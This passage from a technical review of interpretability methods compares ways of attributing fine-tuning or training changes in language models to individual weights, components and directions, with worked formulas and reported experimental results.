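For a sample of single steps, Ruscio and colleagues also integrated along the straight segment between the weights before and after. For the OLMo step whose first-order estimate had the wrong sign, the integral assigns +0.310 to the stored gradients and −0.022 to the current gradient, which add up to the actual rise in loss. Of 252 paths for the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, 48 failed at least one check of numerical reliability.

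Ruscio and colleagues tested whether the stored gradients cause forgetting by erasing the momentum partway through a 32-step training run and rescaling the next step to its original length. Erasing it lowered the final loss on the old task in all six Adam runs, which supports the attribution. Part of the benefit may come from slower learning of the new task. When they compared Pythia models at equal loss on the new task, the advantage was 0.026 nats at one target loss and vanished at a stricter one. The immediate effect of erasing the momentum also varied, and in one SmolLM2 run keeping it protected the old task better.

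### Scoring directions instead of weights

A skill need not line up with individual weights. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, adapted LCA to directions that can combine movements of any weights in the model. Their method, POLCA, also scores each training example separately. For a direction b of length 1, the first-order score of one step is

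(b · ∇L) × (b · Δθ)

where L is the loss on one example and Δθ is the movement in that step. The first factor is the slope along b, and the second is how far the weights moved along it.

POLCA takes its directions from the Hessian of the loss. At regular checkpoints it adds the direction of greatest curvature that is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Because these directions have high curvature, POLCA includes a second-order term, ½λ(b · Δθ)², where λ is the curvature along direction b for a given example. Calculating λ for every example would take too much compute, so POLCA estimates it from the curvature for the whole dataset.

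Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a transformer with 9 million weights to add three-digit numbers and grouped the output digits whose scores followed similar curves during training. They wanted to see whether any group corresponded to carrying a 1 from the previous column. With ordinary loss curves, at most 51% of a group's digits involved a carry. The maximum was 79% with weight-by-weight LCA scores and 97% with POLCA.

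The curvature term contributed little. The best group still reached 95% without it, and the paper describes the curves with and without it as very similar. Even random directions reached 90%, though they were much worse for detecting sudden improvements late in training. The comparison with LCA is also somewhat uneven, because it used only the 50 weights that were largest at the end of training.

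POLCA's scores don't account for the whole change in loss. Fifty directions cover only a small part of a space with 9 million dimensions, and the second-order term leaves out interactions between directions. A direction may also be spread over many heads and layers, so a high score doesn't by itself locate a skill in the network. The method is better suited to finding when a model learned something and which examples depend on it. Kangaslahti and colleagues tested only small models, since the Hessian calculations and frequent checkpoints need a lot of compute and storage for larger ones.

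### Straight lines in image restoration

The closest precedent for scoring a finished fine-tuning update comes from image processing. In *Finding Discriminative Filters for Specific Degradations in Blind Super-Resolution*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a network to enlarge clean images, then fine-tuned it to remove blur and noise as well. They scored each filter (a small square block of weights) by integrating the gradient of the restoration error along the straight line between the two models' weights, using 100 points.

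Each filter's specificity to blur was measured as the absolute value of its score on blurred images minus the absolute value of its score on images with other defects. Masking the 1% of filters that ranked highest on this measure removed the network's ability to sharpen blurred images but left its ability to remove noise. Ranking filters by the size of their weight change could not have separated the two abilities, because that ranking is the same for every metric. The masking result is evidence only for the ranking. The scores no longer sum to the change in error once their absolute values are taken and subtracted.

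Xie and colleagues also explain why they fine-tuned one model from the other instead of comparing two unrelated networks. The old model should lack the ability under study but otherwise produce the same images, and it should be close to the new model so that little else changes along the line between them. An ordinary base model only partly meets these conditions, since fine-tuning often changes style and format along with the ability.

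*Restoring Without Forgetting* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) uses straight-line scores to decide which filters a network should adapt for each new restoration task. The method averages over 50 points and eight small batches of images, selects the highest-scoring layers, and then selects filters within them. On a sequence of three tasks, the full method reached an average image quality of 35.57 decibels, compared with 35.32 without layer selection and 35.18 without filter selection. Selection seems to help a little, but the main ablation doesn't compare path-integrated scores with first-order ones, so it doesn't show that the extra gradients were worth computing.

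### Choosing a path

The training path suits finding which components lowered the loss as the model learned, because the answer depends partly on the order in which they changed, and only the training path contains that order. But two runs could reach identical weights by different routes and give their components different scores, even though the finished models behave identically. Following the path also requires checkpoints from throughout training, which developers rarely publish.

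The straight line depends only on the old and new weights, so anyone with both models can reproduce the scores. All the weights move together, each by the same fraction of its total change, so no component gets credit for changing first. These are good reasons to use the straight line as a convention, but they don't make its way of dividing an interaction between components the correct one. Xie and colleagues call it only "direct yet effective".

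The straight line may also pass through weights that no trained model ever had. Suppose the metric falls by 3 halfway along the line and then recovers to finish 1 above its starting value. The scores still sum to 1, but they include the fall and recovery of interpolated models that never existed in training. Kangaslahti and colleagues cite evidence that, late in training, the loss has no hump on the line between two checkpoints with similar capabilities. Fine-tuning that adds a new ability may change the model's capabilities too much for this to apply. Measuring the metric at the K points, which the procedure visits anyway, is an easy way to check for a hump.

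In RL, the weights move almost linearly, so the training path and the straight line may give similar scores, though oscillations along the training path can add up to a difference. If a few checkpoints are available, a useful compromise is to join them with straight segments and add up each component's scores across the segments. Within each segment, the scores of all components sum to the change in the metric between the two checkpoints it joins.

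When only the endpoints are available, we can test how much the choice of path matters by changing the order of the updates. One path might update all the attention heads first and then everything else, and another the reverse. If a component ranks highly on both paths and on the straight line, its rank probably doesn't depend on how we divide the interactions between the two groups. If its score changes sign between paths, the scores still add up to the correct total change, but no single number describes that component's contribution.

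## Corrections developed for attribution patching

Attribution patching makes the same first-order approximation as weight attribution, but for activations. Researchers have studied its errors more closely and developed several ways to reduce them, some of which also work for weight changes.

### From activations to weights

Activation patching compares one model's activations on two inputs. For example, we might run a model on a prompt about Barcelona and another about Beijing, replace one head's output in the first run with its output from the second, and measure the change in the metric R. If a is the original output and a + δ the replacement, the exact effect is R(a + δ) − R(a), and attribution patching estimates it as ∇_a R · δ. Weight attribution compares two sets of weights on one input, but its estimate has the same form, with θ in place of a and Δθ_c in place of δ. Corrections that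 rely only on calculus therefore carry over.

Changing a component's weights doesn't change its input, which comes from earlier layers. Patching its fine-tuned weights into the base model therefore has the same effect as an activation patch that replaces its output, at every token position, with what the new weights compute from the old input. This doesn't hold for weights that several layers share.

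First-order weight scores have an extra source of error, because they linearise the component's own computation as well as the later layers' response. The size of the errors in attribution patching also doesn't predict their size for weight scores, because swapping Barcelona for Beijing in a prompt may change a head's output far more than fine-tuning does, or far less.

### Measured errors

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) made an early comparison between attribution patching and exact patching, using a small transformer that completes Python docstrings. Both methods scored edges, the connections that carry one component's output into another. The attribution patching estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, and Syed and colleagues took this to mean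 that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

The slope alone doesn't show this. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation here is √0.27, or about 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 means the estimates and the exact effects had almost the same spread. For the largest outliers, however, Syed and colleagues measured the metric at points between the two activations. The metric levelled off between them, so its initial slope overestimated those effects.

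The estimates were still useful for choosing edges. In two of three tasks, they were better than an automated search based on exact patching at recovering circuits, the subnetworks that researchers had identified by hand.

More recent measurements show that the error depends on where we patch. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, report a median relative error of 4.1% for attention heads in Pythia-410M and 45.4% for the whole residual stream. For MLP neurons, the error was 4.3% when they patched the neuron's output but 35.2% when they patched the input to its activation function. The second case is closer to weight attribution, because a change to a neuron's input weights also passes through the activation function.

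### Missed components and AtP\*

Testing the top candidates by exact patching corrects estimates that are too high, but a component whose estimate is too low may never be tested. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two common causes of these false negatives.

Attribution patching can be inaccurate because of attention saturation or cancellation. When attention is saturated, the gradient through the softmax is close to zero, even if the full change would redirect the attention. Cancellation occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects largely offset each other. Suppose a component raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total of 0.10. If the linear estimate overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

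Their improved method, AtP\*, corrects for saturation by recomputing the attention softmax:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the queries, keys and attention weights.
2. Combine the second prompt's query with the first prompt's keys, and compute the resulting attention weights exactly. Do the same for each changed key.
3. Multiply the change in attention weights by the metric's gradient with respect to those weights.

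This takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together. In the earlier example, where a head's attention on a token rises by 0.995 but the slopes predict 0.03, recomputing gives exactly 0.995. The only remaining approximation is in how the later layers respond.

The same idea gives a correction for weight changes, which is a derivation here and not a published result. Store every component's input from the base model's run, compute its output o_t at each position t with the old and the new weights, and use

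score = Σ_t g_t · (o_t^new − o_t^old)

where g_t is the gradient of the metric with respect to the output at position t. This removes all the error that arises inside the component. If a SwiGLU neuron's three factors all double, for instance, the formula uses the true 700% increase in their product instead of the first-order 300%. Since every component can use the inputs from the same base run, the extra cost is roughly that of another forward pass.

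AtP\* addresses cancellation with GradDrop, which blocks the gradient through one layer's contribution to the residual stream, recalculates all the scores, repeats this for every layer, and averages the absolute values. A model with 32 layers needs 32 extra backward passes. GradDrop would work for weight scores too, but taking absolute values discards their signs, so the results are only useful for choosing candidates to test.

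Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. Both changes reduced false negatives, though GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellations differed from prompt to prompt. They evaluated how well the method ranks components, but not how accurately it estimates the sizes of the effects.

They also provide a check for components that the method still misses. It patches random subsets of the low-ranked components and, for each component, compares the average effect of the subsets with and without it. The differences give an upper confidence bound on the largest missed effect. Random subsets of weight patches would work the same way, as long as the components' effects roughly add up.

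### Linear attribution in reward models

A reward model is a network trained to score the quality of a response with a single number. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that "linear attribution" does not predict the effects of patching in two such models, Skywork and ArmoRM. The last step of a reward model is a dot product between the final residual stream and a fixed weight vector, w_r. Linear attribution here means the dot product of w_r with what each attention or MLP layer added to the stream at the last token, not gradient times change. These dot products add up to the reward, apart from the contribution of the embedding and a constant.

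The average rank correlation between linear attribution and patching effects was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On one Skywork example, the last MLP layer had the highest attribution (5.60), while the first had the largest patching effect (30.31).

This is unsurprising, because the dot product captures only a layer's direct contribution to the final sum, and the first MLP layer affects the reward mainly by changing what every later layer receives. A gradient includes these indirect effects, at least to first order. The patches also replaced a layer's output at every token, while the attribution covered only the last one.

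The evidence is also limited, because Nadaf used one pair of responses for each of three qualities in each model. The six correlations ranged from −0.445 to +0.125. This result is a good reason not to use dot products with w_r as a shortcut when attributing a change in a reward model, but the experiment didn't test first-order scores.

### Paths that avoid flat regions

Integrated gradients, the activation version of the path-integrated score, averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, found that for one edge in GPT-2 the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifth of the straight line. They argue that points in these flat regions make the scores unreliable, and propose a path that adapts to the model:

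1. Start at the original activation.
2. Compute the gradient of the squared distance between the model's current output and its output with the replacement activation.
3. Take a step of fixed length in the direction that reduces this distance fastest.
4. Repeat for a chosen number of steps, usually five, and average the metric's gradient over the points visited.
5. Multiply the average by the full difference between the two activations.

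They kept the highest-scoring 2.5% of GPT-2 Small's edges, replaced the activations on all the others, and measured how much of the original behaviour remained. On a task that requires naming the right person in a sentence, 80.1% remained with the adaptive path, 62.4% with the straight line and 56.9% with a single gradient. Computing the scores took 232.5, 49.7 and 12.6 seconds respectively. On a task about comparing years, the three methods were much closer, at 99.8%, 97.6% and 96.3%.

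These percentages show which edges work well together as a circuit, but not how closely the scores match exact patching effects. It is doubtful that an adaptive path would improve the scores. A gradient near zero is correct where the metric is flat. The straight line needs enough points to cover the steep part, and five may be too few.

The adaptive scores are also not guaranteed to sum to the actual change. A path integral multiplies each gradient by the step taken at that point, whereas step 5 multiplies the average gradient by the overall difference. The update rule doesn't ensure that the path ends exactly at the replacement activation, either. For weight changes, adding points to the straight line is simpler and keeps the guarantee.

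### A reliability score and a second-order correction

Zhang and Wang correct attribution patching with the next term of the Taylor expansion. If H is the Hessian of the metric with respect to the patched activation, the corrected estimate is

∇_a R · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

They also divide the size of the second term by the size of the first to get a reliability score:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇_a R · δ|

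A high score means the first-order estimate is unreliable, despite the score's name. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those with an error above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had an error that large.

The score can flag saturation that the correction can't fix. For the head whose attention rises by 0.995, the score is about 6, which is a clear warning, but the correction raises the estimate only from 0.03 to 0.21. The score can also miss errors, because it uses the curvature at the starting point. In the earlier log-probability example, the component that raises s from −2 to 2 has a score of 0.24, below the threshold, although its error is 43% of the estimate.

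Curvature inside the patched component predicts these errors poorly. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than the component's own curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. A correction based only on a neuron's own activation function made the estimates worse. This is a reason for caution about the recomputed weight score above, which leaves all the error from later layers in place.

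When the activation changes a lot, the second-order term can overshoot. The multi-step version divides the change into K equal steps, computes a new gradient and second-order term at the start of each, and adds up the results. If the third derivatives are bounded, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/K². Zhang and Wang measured errors on the five heads with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects:

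| Model and task | First-order | Second-order | Five steps | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, naming a person | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, naming a person | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, naming a person | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |

The multi-step correction with five second-order steps needs about ten backward passes per head, as does integrated gradients with ten points. With this number of passes, the two methods were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the multi-step correction did better on the other two.

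The remaining errors on the Pythia and Gemma tasks are puzzling. Integrated gradients for a single head should converge to its exact effect as the number of points grows, but on Pythia the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. Most of this error probably comes from something other than curvature along the path, such as a mismatch between the estimated intervention and the measured one.

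A separate second-order correction for each head also takes more compute than measuring the effect exactly, because it needs a forward pass and two backward passes per head, while exact activation patching needs only one forward pass. The correction saves compute only if one calculation serves all the heads. Zhang and Wang describe such a calculation in an appendix. On Pythia-410M, it took 2.2 seconds per prompt for all components, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching. But the shared calculation also brings in interactions between heads, as happens in the weight version.

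### The second-order correction for a weight change

What follows is a derivation. Zhang and Wang's experiments cover activations, not fine-tuning updates.

The Hessian of a model with a billion weights would have 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. We need only its product with the update, HΔθ, which has one entry per weight. This Hessian-vector product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights start to move along the update. To compute the corrected scores:

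1. Compute the gradient ∇R(θ) at the base model and keep the computation graph, so that the software can differentiate the gradient itself.
2. Multiply the gradient by the update, treated as a constant, to get the single number ∇R(θ) · Δθ.
3. Differentiate this number with respect to the weights. The result is HΔθ.
4. For each component c, add half the dot product of Δθ_c with its part of HΔθ to the first-order score.

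Writing Δ_c for Δθ_c, the corrected score is

∇_c R · Δ_c + ½ Δ_c · (HΔθ)_c

and the correction expands to

½ Δ_c · (HΔθ)_c = ½ Δ_cᵀH_cc Δ_c + ½ Σ_{d≠c} Δ_cᵀH_cd Δ_d

The first term is the curvature within component c. The sum contains half of the interaction between c and each other component, so each pair's interaction is split equally between the two. The corrected scores add up to the full second-order expansion. They omit interactions among three or more components and any change in curvature as the weights change.

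In the earlier example, R = w₁w₂ and the weights move from (1, 1) to (2, 3). The first-order scores are 1 and 2, and the product HΔθ is (2, 1). The corrections are ½ × 1 × 2 = 1 and ½ × 2 × 1 = 1, so the corrected scores are 2 and 3. They sum to the actual change of 5 and match the straight-line path scores.

A single gradient taken halfway between the two models is usually a better choice than the second-order correction. It agrees with the corrected score to second order, and its leading error is a quarter as large. It also avoids differentiating a gradient, which takes more memory and doesn't work with some fast attention software. In the log-probability example, the actual rise is 2.11, while the midpoint gradient gives 1.61 and the second-order correction gives 3.39. The correction is more useful for flagging components whose scores may be unreliable, since dividing it by the first-order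 score gives a reliability score for each component.

Neither method estimates the effect of patching one component alone, for which the correction should contain only the H_cc term.

Random signs can isolate the H_cc terms for all components at once. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses this technique for activations. To apply it to weights, multiply each component's update by a random sign, z_c = 1 or −1, to form a vector v, then compute z_c Δ_c · (Hv)_c. The interactions between components then have random signs and average to zero over many draws, which leaves Δ_cᵀH_cc Δ_c. In the product example, equal signs give 2 for w₁ and opposite signs give −2, so the average is zero, which is correct because the metric is linear in w₁. Strong interactions make the estimate noisy, so it may take many draws.

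### Learning a correction from exact measurements

The main proposal of Zhang and colleagues needs no second derivatives. Their method, Guided-AP, measures a few components exactly and uses the errors it finds to correct the rest. For a single prompt it works as follows:

1. Compute first-order estimates for all components.
2. Sort the components by the size of their estimates and divide them into eight equal groups.
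3. Choose a small pilot sample evenly from the groups, and measure the exact effect of each component in it.
4. Subtract each estimate from the exact effect and take the median of these errors.
5. Spend the rest of the budget measuring the components with the largest estimates.
6. Use the exact values where available, and add the median error to every other estimate.

The median matters because a few errors can be very large. If the pilot errors are −0.05, −0.03, −0.02, −0.02 and 0.40, their median is −0.02 but their mean is 0.056, so correcting by the mean would shift most of the estimates in the wrong direction. The pilot also has to represent ordinary components. A correction computed from the components with the largest estimates increased the error in eight of nine settings.

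With 256 measurements per MLP layer of Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP had 17% to 26% less error than measuring the components with the largest estimates for the same running time. On Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 14% to 18%. The time saved varied more. For one Gemma task, reaching an average error of 1% took 2.1 seconds per layer with Guided-AP and 16.4 seconds with measurements alone. On another task, measuring 32 components reached that target in 0.4 seconds, and on a third, Guided-AP did not reach it.

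For averages over many prompts, a second version measures components on some calibration prompts, averages the errors in each component's estimates, and adds that average to the component's average estimate on new prompts. This reduced the error by 75% to 79% on factual recall in two Qwen models, but increased it by 52% in one of them on a task that involves naming a person. Zhang and colleagues think selection bias could explain the increase, because they had measured each component on the prompts where its estimate was largest. In the cases where the calibration helps, they project that it saves more computation than it uses after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

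To use Guided-AP on a fine-tuning update, we would replace the exact activation patches with weight patches, which Zhang and colleagues did not test either. The version for averages looks promising because the weight change is the same for every input, whereas the activation difference varies with the prompt. A component's errors may therefore be more consistent across inputs, although the curvature still depends on the input. Calibration inputs should be chosen at random to avoid the bias that may have spoiled the Qwen result.

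The single-prompt version needs one change, which is to exclude from both the pilot and the correction any component whose weights fine-tuning left untouched. Such a component's effect is exactly zero, so adding the median error would make a correct estimate wrong. These components are common when the developer attached adapters to only some matrices.

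## Telling where a change is stored from where it is used

A first-order score covers only a component's own weight change, so a component that fine-tuning left untouched scores zero even if the new behaviour needs it. Suppose a model learns from fine-tuning that John Doe lives in Tokyo, and can then say that people in his city speak Japanese. Some component had to recognise the name and another had to connect Tokyo to Japanese, and both may have had these abilities since pretraining. Feng and colleagues studied such inferences and defined two further scores for components that the new behaviour relies on, whether or not their weights changed.

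### Three roles and three scores

The method treats every MLP and attention head at every token position as a function y = f(z, W), where z is the component's input, W its weights and y its output. A prime marks a value from the fine-tuned model, and square brackets show what we replace in the base model before measuring the metric R.

An informative component stores the new fact in its weight change. Its exact score is the effect of weight patching:

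I = R[W → W′] − R

A downstream component turns what the informative components produce into the answer. Its score is the change in R when the component keeps its old weights but receives the input it would get in the fine-tuned model:

D = R[y → f(z′, W)] − R

An upstream component supplies the input that informative components need. Its output may be the same as before, but it should matter more once the later layers have their new weights. To measure how much it matters, we replace its output with a constant y\*, its average over the dataset, and see how far R falls. The upstream score is the fall when all later layers have their fine-tuned weights, minus the fall when they have their old ones:

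U = (R[W_late → W′_late] − R[W_late → W′_late, y → y\*]) − (R − R[y → y\*])

Suppose three components in a row multiply an input of 1 by w₁, w₂ and w₃, so that R = w₁w₂w₃. The weights start at 2, 0 and 3, and fine-tuning changes only w₂, from 0 to 1, which raises R from 0 to 6. The second component has an informative score of 6, and the other two have informative scores of zero. The third has a downstream score of 6 because it now receives 2 instead of 0. If y\* is 0, the first has an upstream score of 6 because removing its output now lowers R by 6 but did not change R before fine-tuning.

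The three scores add up to 18, three times the actual change, because they measure the same change at three stages. Only informative scores belong in the sum that we compare with the change in R.

To avoid a separate run for every component, Feng and colleagues replace the exact scores with linear versions. If g is the gradient of R with respect to the component's output in the base model, these are

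Ī = ∇_W R · (W′ − W)

D̄ = g · (f(z′, W) − y)

Ū = (g[W_late → W′_late] − g) · (y − y\*)

The first is the usual first-order score.

### Deriving all three from one quantity

The derivation starts from a component's importance, which is how far R falls when y\* replaces its output. To first order, the importance is g · (f(z, W) − y\*). Now let fine-tuning change all the model's weights slightly, with y\* fixed. By the product rule, the importance changes by

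δg · (y − y\*) + g · (∂f/∂W) δW + g · (∂f/∂z) δz

The second term is the informative score, since by the chain rule g · ∂f/∂W is the gradient of R with respect to W. The third is the downstream score, since f(z′, W) − y is approximately (∂f/∂z) δz. Because all three terms are parts of the same change, Feng and colleagues expect the scores to be comparable in size.

The first term contains the upstream score and something more. The gradient g can change for three reasons:

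δg = (∂g/∂W_late) δW_late + (∂g/∂z) δz + (∂g/∂y) δy

Multiplying the first part by (y − y\*) gives the linear upstream score. The other two parts, which this score omits, arise because the later layers may respond differently to the component's output when its input z changes, as z also reaches them through the residual stream, or when the output itself changes.

In practice, Feng and colleagues use the whole first term as a substitute for the upstream score. Computing the upstream score itself requires rerunning the later layers for every component, whereas the substitute needs only one backward pass through each model. But the substitute can be high even when no later weight has changed. Suppose a later layer multiplies the component's output by its input, so that g = z. If changes in earlier layers raise z from 1 to 2 while y stays at 3, and y\* is 0, the substitute is (2 − 1) × 3 = 3,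 but the upstream score is zero.

### Two-step inferences in OLMo-7b

Feng and colleagues built two small datasets from 20 invented names and 20 cities. In the First-hop dataset, the model trains on facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and must then say which language people speak in John Doe's city. In the Second-hop dataset, it trains on facts such as "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" and must then name the mayor of the city that contains a certain landmark. Both tests require the model to combine a new fact with one it already knew, but the new fact is the first step of the inference in First-hop and the second step in Second-hop.

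They fine-tuned OLMo-7b, an open model with 7 billion weights, on the facts alone, and computed the scores on the inferences, which they call implications. The highest scores were in these places:

| Dataset | Upstream | Informative | Downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-hop | – | Early and middle MLPs, at the person's name | Late MLPs and attention heads, at the last token |
| Second-hop | Early and middle MLPs, at the landmark | Late MLPs, at the last token | – |

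This fits a model that first looks up the city and then uses it. It also shows that a component's role can differ between datasets, since the late MLPs process a new fact in one dataset and store it in the other. Some late attention heads also had high informative scores, although earlier research had mostly described attention heads as moving facts and MLPs as storing them.

### Resetting blocks of layers

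If the informative scores are right, First-hop implications should depend on weight changes in the early and middle layers, and Second-hop implications on changes in the late ones. To test this, Feng and colleagues restored the base weights of either the first 24 layers or the last 8 after fine-tuning. They also repeated the fine-tuning with one block frozen from the start. The table gives the mean rank of the correct answer among the possible answers, where 0 is perfect and guessing among 20 answers would give 9.5:

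| Layers kept at their base weights | First-hop facts | First-hop implications | Second-hop facts | Second-hop implications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24, reset after training | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Last 8, reset after training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
| First 24, frozen during training | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8, frozen during training | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |

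Both resets had the predicted effect. Resetting the first 24 layers brought performance on First-hop implications close to guessing but hardly affected Second-hop ones, even though it undid the changes to three quarters of the layers. Resetting the last 8 layers harmed performance only on Second-hop implications.

The late layers also show the difference between storage and use. On the First-hop dataset, they had high downstream scores, yet undoing their weight changes did not hurt performance. The model uses these layers to answer, but it can do so with their old weights.

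The last two rows show that the model can learn the facts perfectly in either block, but the block determines which inferences the model can draw. Freezing the first 24 layers even improved Second-hop implications, from 1.80 to 0.50, perhaps because the late layers then had to learn facts that the early layers would otherwise have learned.

This is good evidence that the linear scores can identify the right region of a network, but much weaker evidence that they can identify single components. Each block contains many attention heads and MLPs at every token position, so errors in individual scores could cancel within a block. The resets also start from the fine-tuned model, whereas the informative score estimates the effect of patching a component into the base model. Earlier studies had already placed the first step in early-middle layers and the second in late ones, so the right region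 could have been identified without the scores.

Feng and colleagues don't report exact scores alongside the linear ones. The closest they come to testing individual components is in an appendix, which builds on another experiment in which they invented two relations, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained the model on the facts first and then on the implications. The second stage should teach it to get from Tokyo to the tiger. When they added only the second stage's weight change to a model trained on different pairs of names and cities, the mean rank of that model's implications improved from 9.13 to 1.13. With a control weight change, from training on the implications without the facts, the mean rank was 8.38. So a weight change can store a way of processing facts as well as the facts themselves.

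The appendix compares the informative scores for this transferred change with the downstream scores for a later update that taught the model new facts. Components that learned the processing in the first update should carry it out in the second, so the two sets of scores should agree. The correlation was positive but weak for both MLPs and attention heads. The mismatch could reflect errors in the linear approximation or real differences between the two updates.

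The results also depend on the training run. OLMo learned the facts at learning rates of both 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, but drew the inferences much less well at the higher rate. The main experiments use the rates that produced the inferences most reliably. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 models showed weaker and more fragile effects, and Feng and colleagues mapped the scores only in OLMo. A run that memorised the same facts without drawing the inferences might produce a different map.

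### Two routes to the same fact

Exact weight patching can also show where a change is stored and where it is used. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) switches between base and fine-tuned weights from token to token. For example, the model might process an actor's name with its fine-tuned weights and the rest of the sentence with its base weights.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned four language models on invented film casts and tested whether the models could name an actor's co-star. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer restored nearly full performance. Using them everywhere except those two places left the models performing about as poorly as before fine-tuning. In some models and sentences, one of the two places was enough by itself, so a model can have two partly redundant routes to the same fact.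 Leaving out the fine-tuned weights at the last token reduced accuracy to nearly zero in three of the models but did much less harm in GPT2-XL.

Nief and colleagues then separated learning a fact from learning the form of the task by training one model on the facts to be tested and another on sentences of the same form without those facts. In Gemma and Llama, nearly all the benefit at the last token came from the fact-trained model's MLPs and attention output matrices. The other attention weights could come from the model that had learned only the form.

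The same control is cheap for first-order scores. If two updates start from the same base model, one trained on the facts and the other only on the form, the difference between a component's two scores is

∇_c R · (Δθ_fact,c − Δθ_form,c)

If a component's high score nearly disappears after this subtraction, the component probably learned the form of the task. The control needs a second fine-tuning run but no new gradients.

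Activation patching is less suited to telling where a change is stored from where it is used. Replacing part of the residual stream also overwrites everything that earlier layers wrote there, so it doesn't show whether a component retrieved the fact or only passed it on. Nief and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier finding by Geva and colleagues that disabling attention harmed fact completion more than disabling MLPs. The findings are compatible, since attention may be essential for moving information even if its weights hold little of the new fact.

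Most of these experiments used templated sentences, and all involved a single step of recall. In a smaller test on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, the same two places mattered, but each had a weaker effect by itself.

### Predicting which components will matter

Some developers use localisation to find the components that the base model uses for a task, then fine-tune only those. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption behind this by fine-tuning all the weights of Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B and repeatedly measuring the causal effect of each connection between components. The pattern of effects shifted substantially during training, even on a pronoun task that the base model already got right more than 85% of the time. The components that were important before fine-tuning were therefore a poor guide to those that were important afterwards.

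Attention components shifted more than MLPs in these experiments. Part of that gap may arise because the measure adds up changes over all connections, and attention has many more separate matrices.

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, proposed a way to predict the later pattern from the base model. They begin with the attribution patching score of a component, E = d · g, where d is the difference between its activations a on two prompts and g is the gradient of the metric R with respect to a. Both depend on the model's weights, so a weight change Δθ gives

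E(θ + Δθ) ≈ E(θ) + (∂d/∂θ Δθ) · g + d · (∂²R/∂a∂θ) Δθ

The first correction accounts for changes in the activations. The second contains a mixed second derivative, which is the rate at which the metric's sensitivity to the activation changes as the weights change. The derivation uses the same product rule as the three scores of Feng and colleagues, and the mixed term corresponds to their upstream score. For example, if R = aw, d = 2 and w = 0, the component's score in the base model is zero. If fine-tuning raises w to 1, the mixed term adds 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, which equals the component's score after fine-tuning.

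The formula requires the weight change, which doesn't exist before fine-tuning. Chen, Zhu and Wang get a direction from a brief training run on 1% of the data, for one epoch at 1% of the usual learning rate. They then extend this small change by a factor K. If S is the gradient of E with respect to the weights, their estimate is

E(θ) + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

They average the result over ten values of K. They avoid computing the mixed derivative by subtracting the base model's activation gradient from the briefly trained model's.

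This estimate assumes that fine-tuning continues in roughly the direction it starts in. It may also be more complicated than necessary, because the formula approximates the attribution score at the weights θ + KΔθ, and loading those weights would let anyone compute the score directly. Chen, Zhu and Wang compare their method with scores from the base model and from the briefly trained model, but not with this simpler alternative.

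The predictions were tested by fully fine-tuning Mistral-7B on four tasks and comparing its 50 most important components with the predicted 50. The overlap was 28% to 36%, compared with 18% to 24% for rankings from the base model and 18% to 22% for rankings from the briefly trained model. The method is better than either, but it still misses about two thirds of the important components. It would help to know how much the top 50 overlaps between two independent fine-tuning runs, since no prediction could be expected to do much better than that.

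This was also not entirely a prediction, because Chen, Zhu and Wang chose the range of K for each task by comparing their estimates with the fully fine-tuned model. But they found a pattern that could guide the choice for a new task. Values from 10 to 80 worked well when the base model's accuracy was near zero, and values below 10 worked well when it was already high.

The predicted ranking also determined the size of each component's low-rank adapter. Average accuracy on arithmetic was 100% with this ranking, compared with 99.6% with the ranking from the briefly trained model, 83.5% with the ranking from the base model and 76.4% with a random ranking. The advantage over the briefly trained model's ranking grew on harder arithmetic. On language understanding, all of these methods scored between 96% and 98% in one table, but another table lists the score for the predicted ranking as exactly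 ten points lower.

Good results from tuning are weak evidence that the prediction was right. On a Boolean logic task, one choice of K gave an overlap of only 24% and still led to 98.8% accuracy. The method also predicts which components the fine-tuned model will use, whereas developers use it to choose which components to train, and a component can be essential without needing any training. In OLMo, the late layers helped answer First-hop questions, yet freezing them during fine-tuning only moved the mean rank from 0.00 to 0.10.

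### What a high score allows us to say

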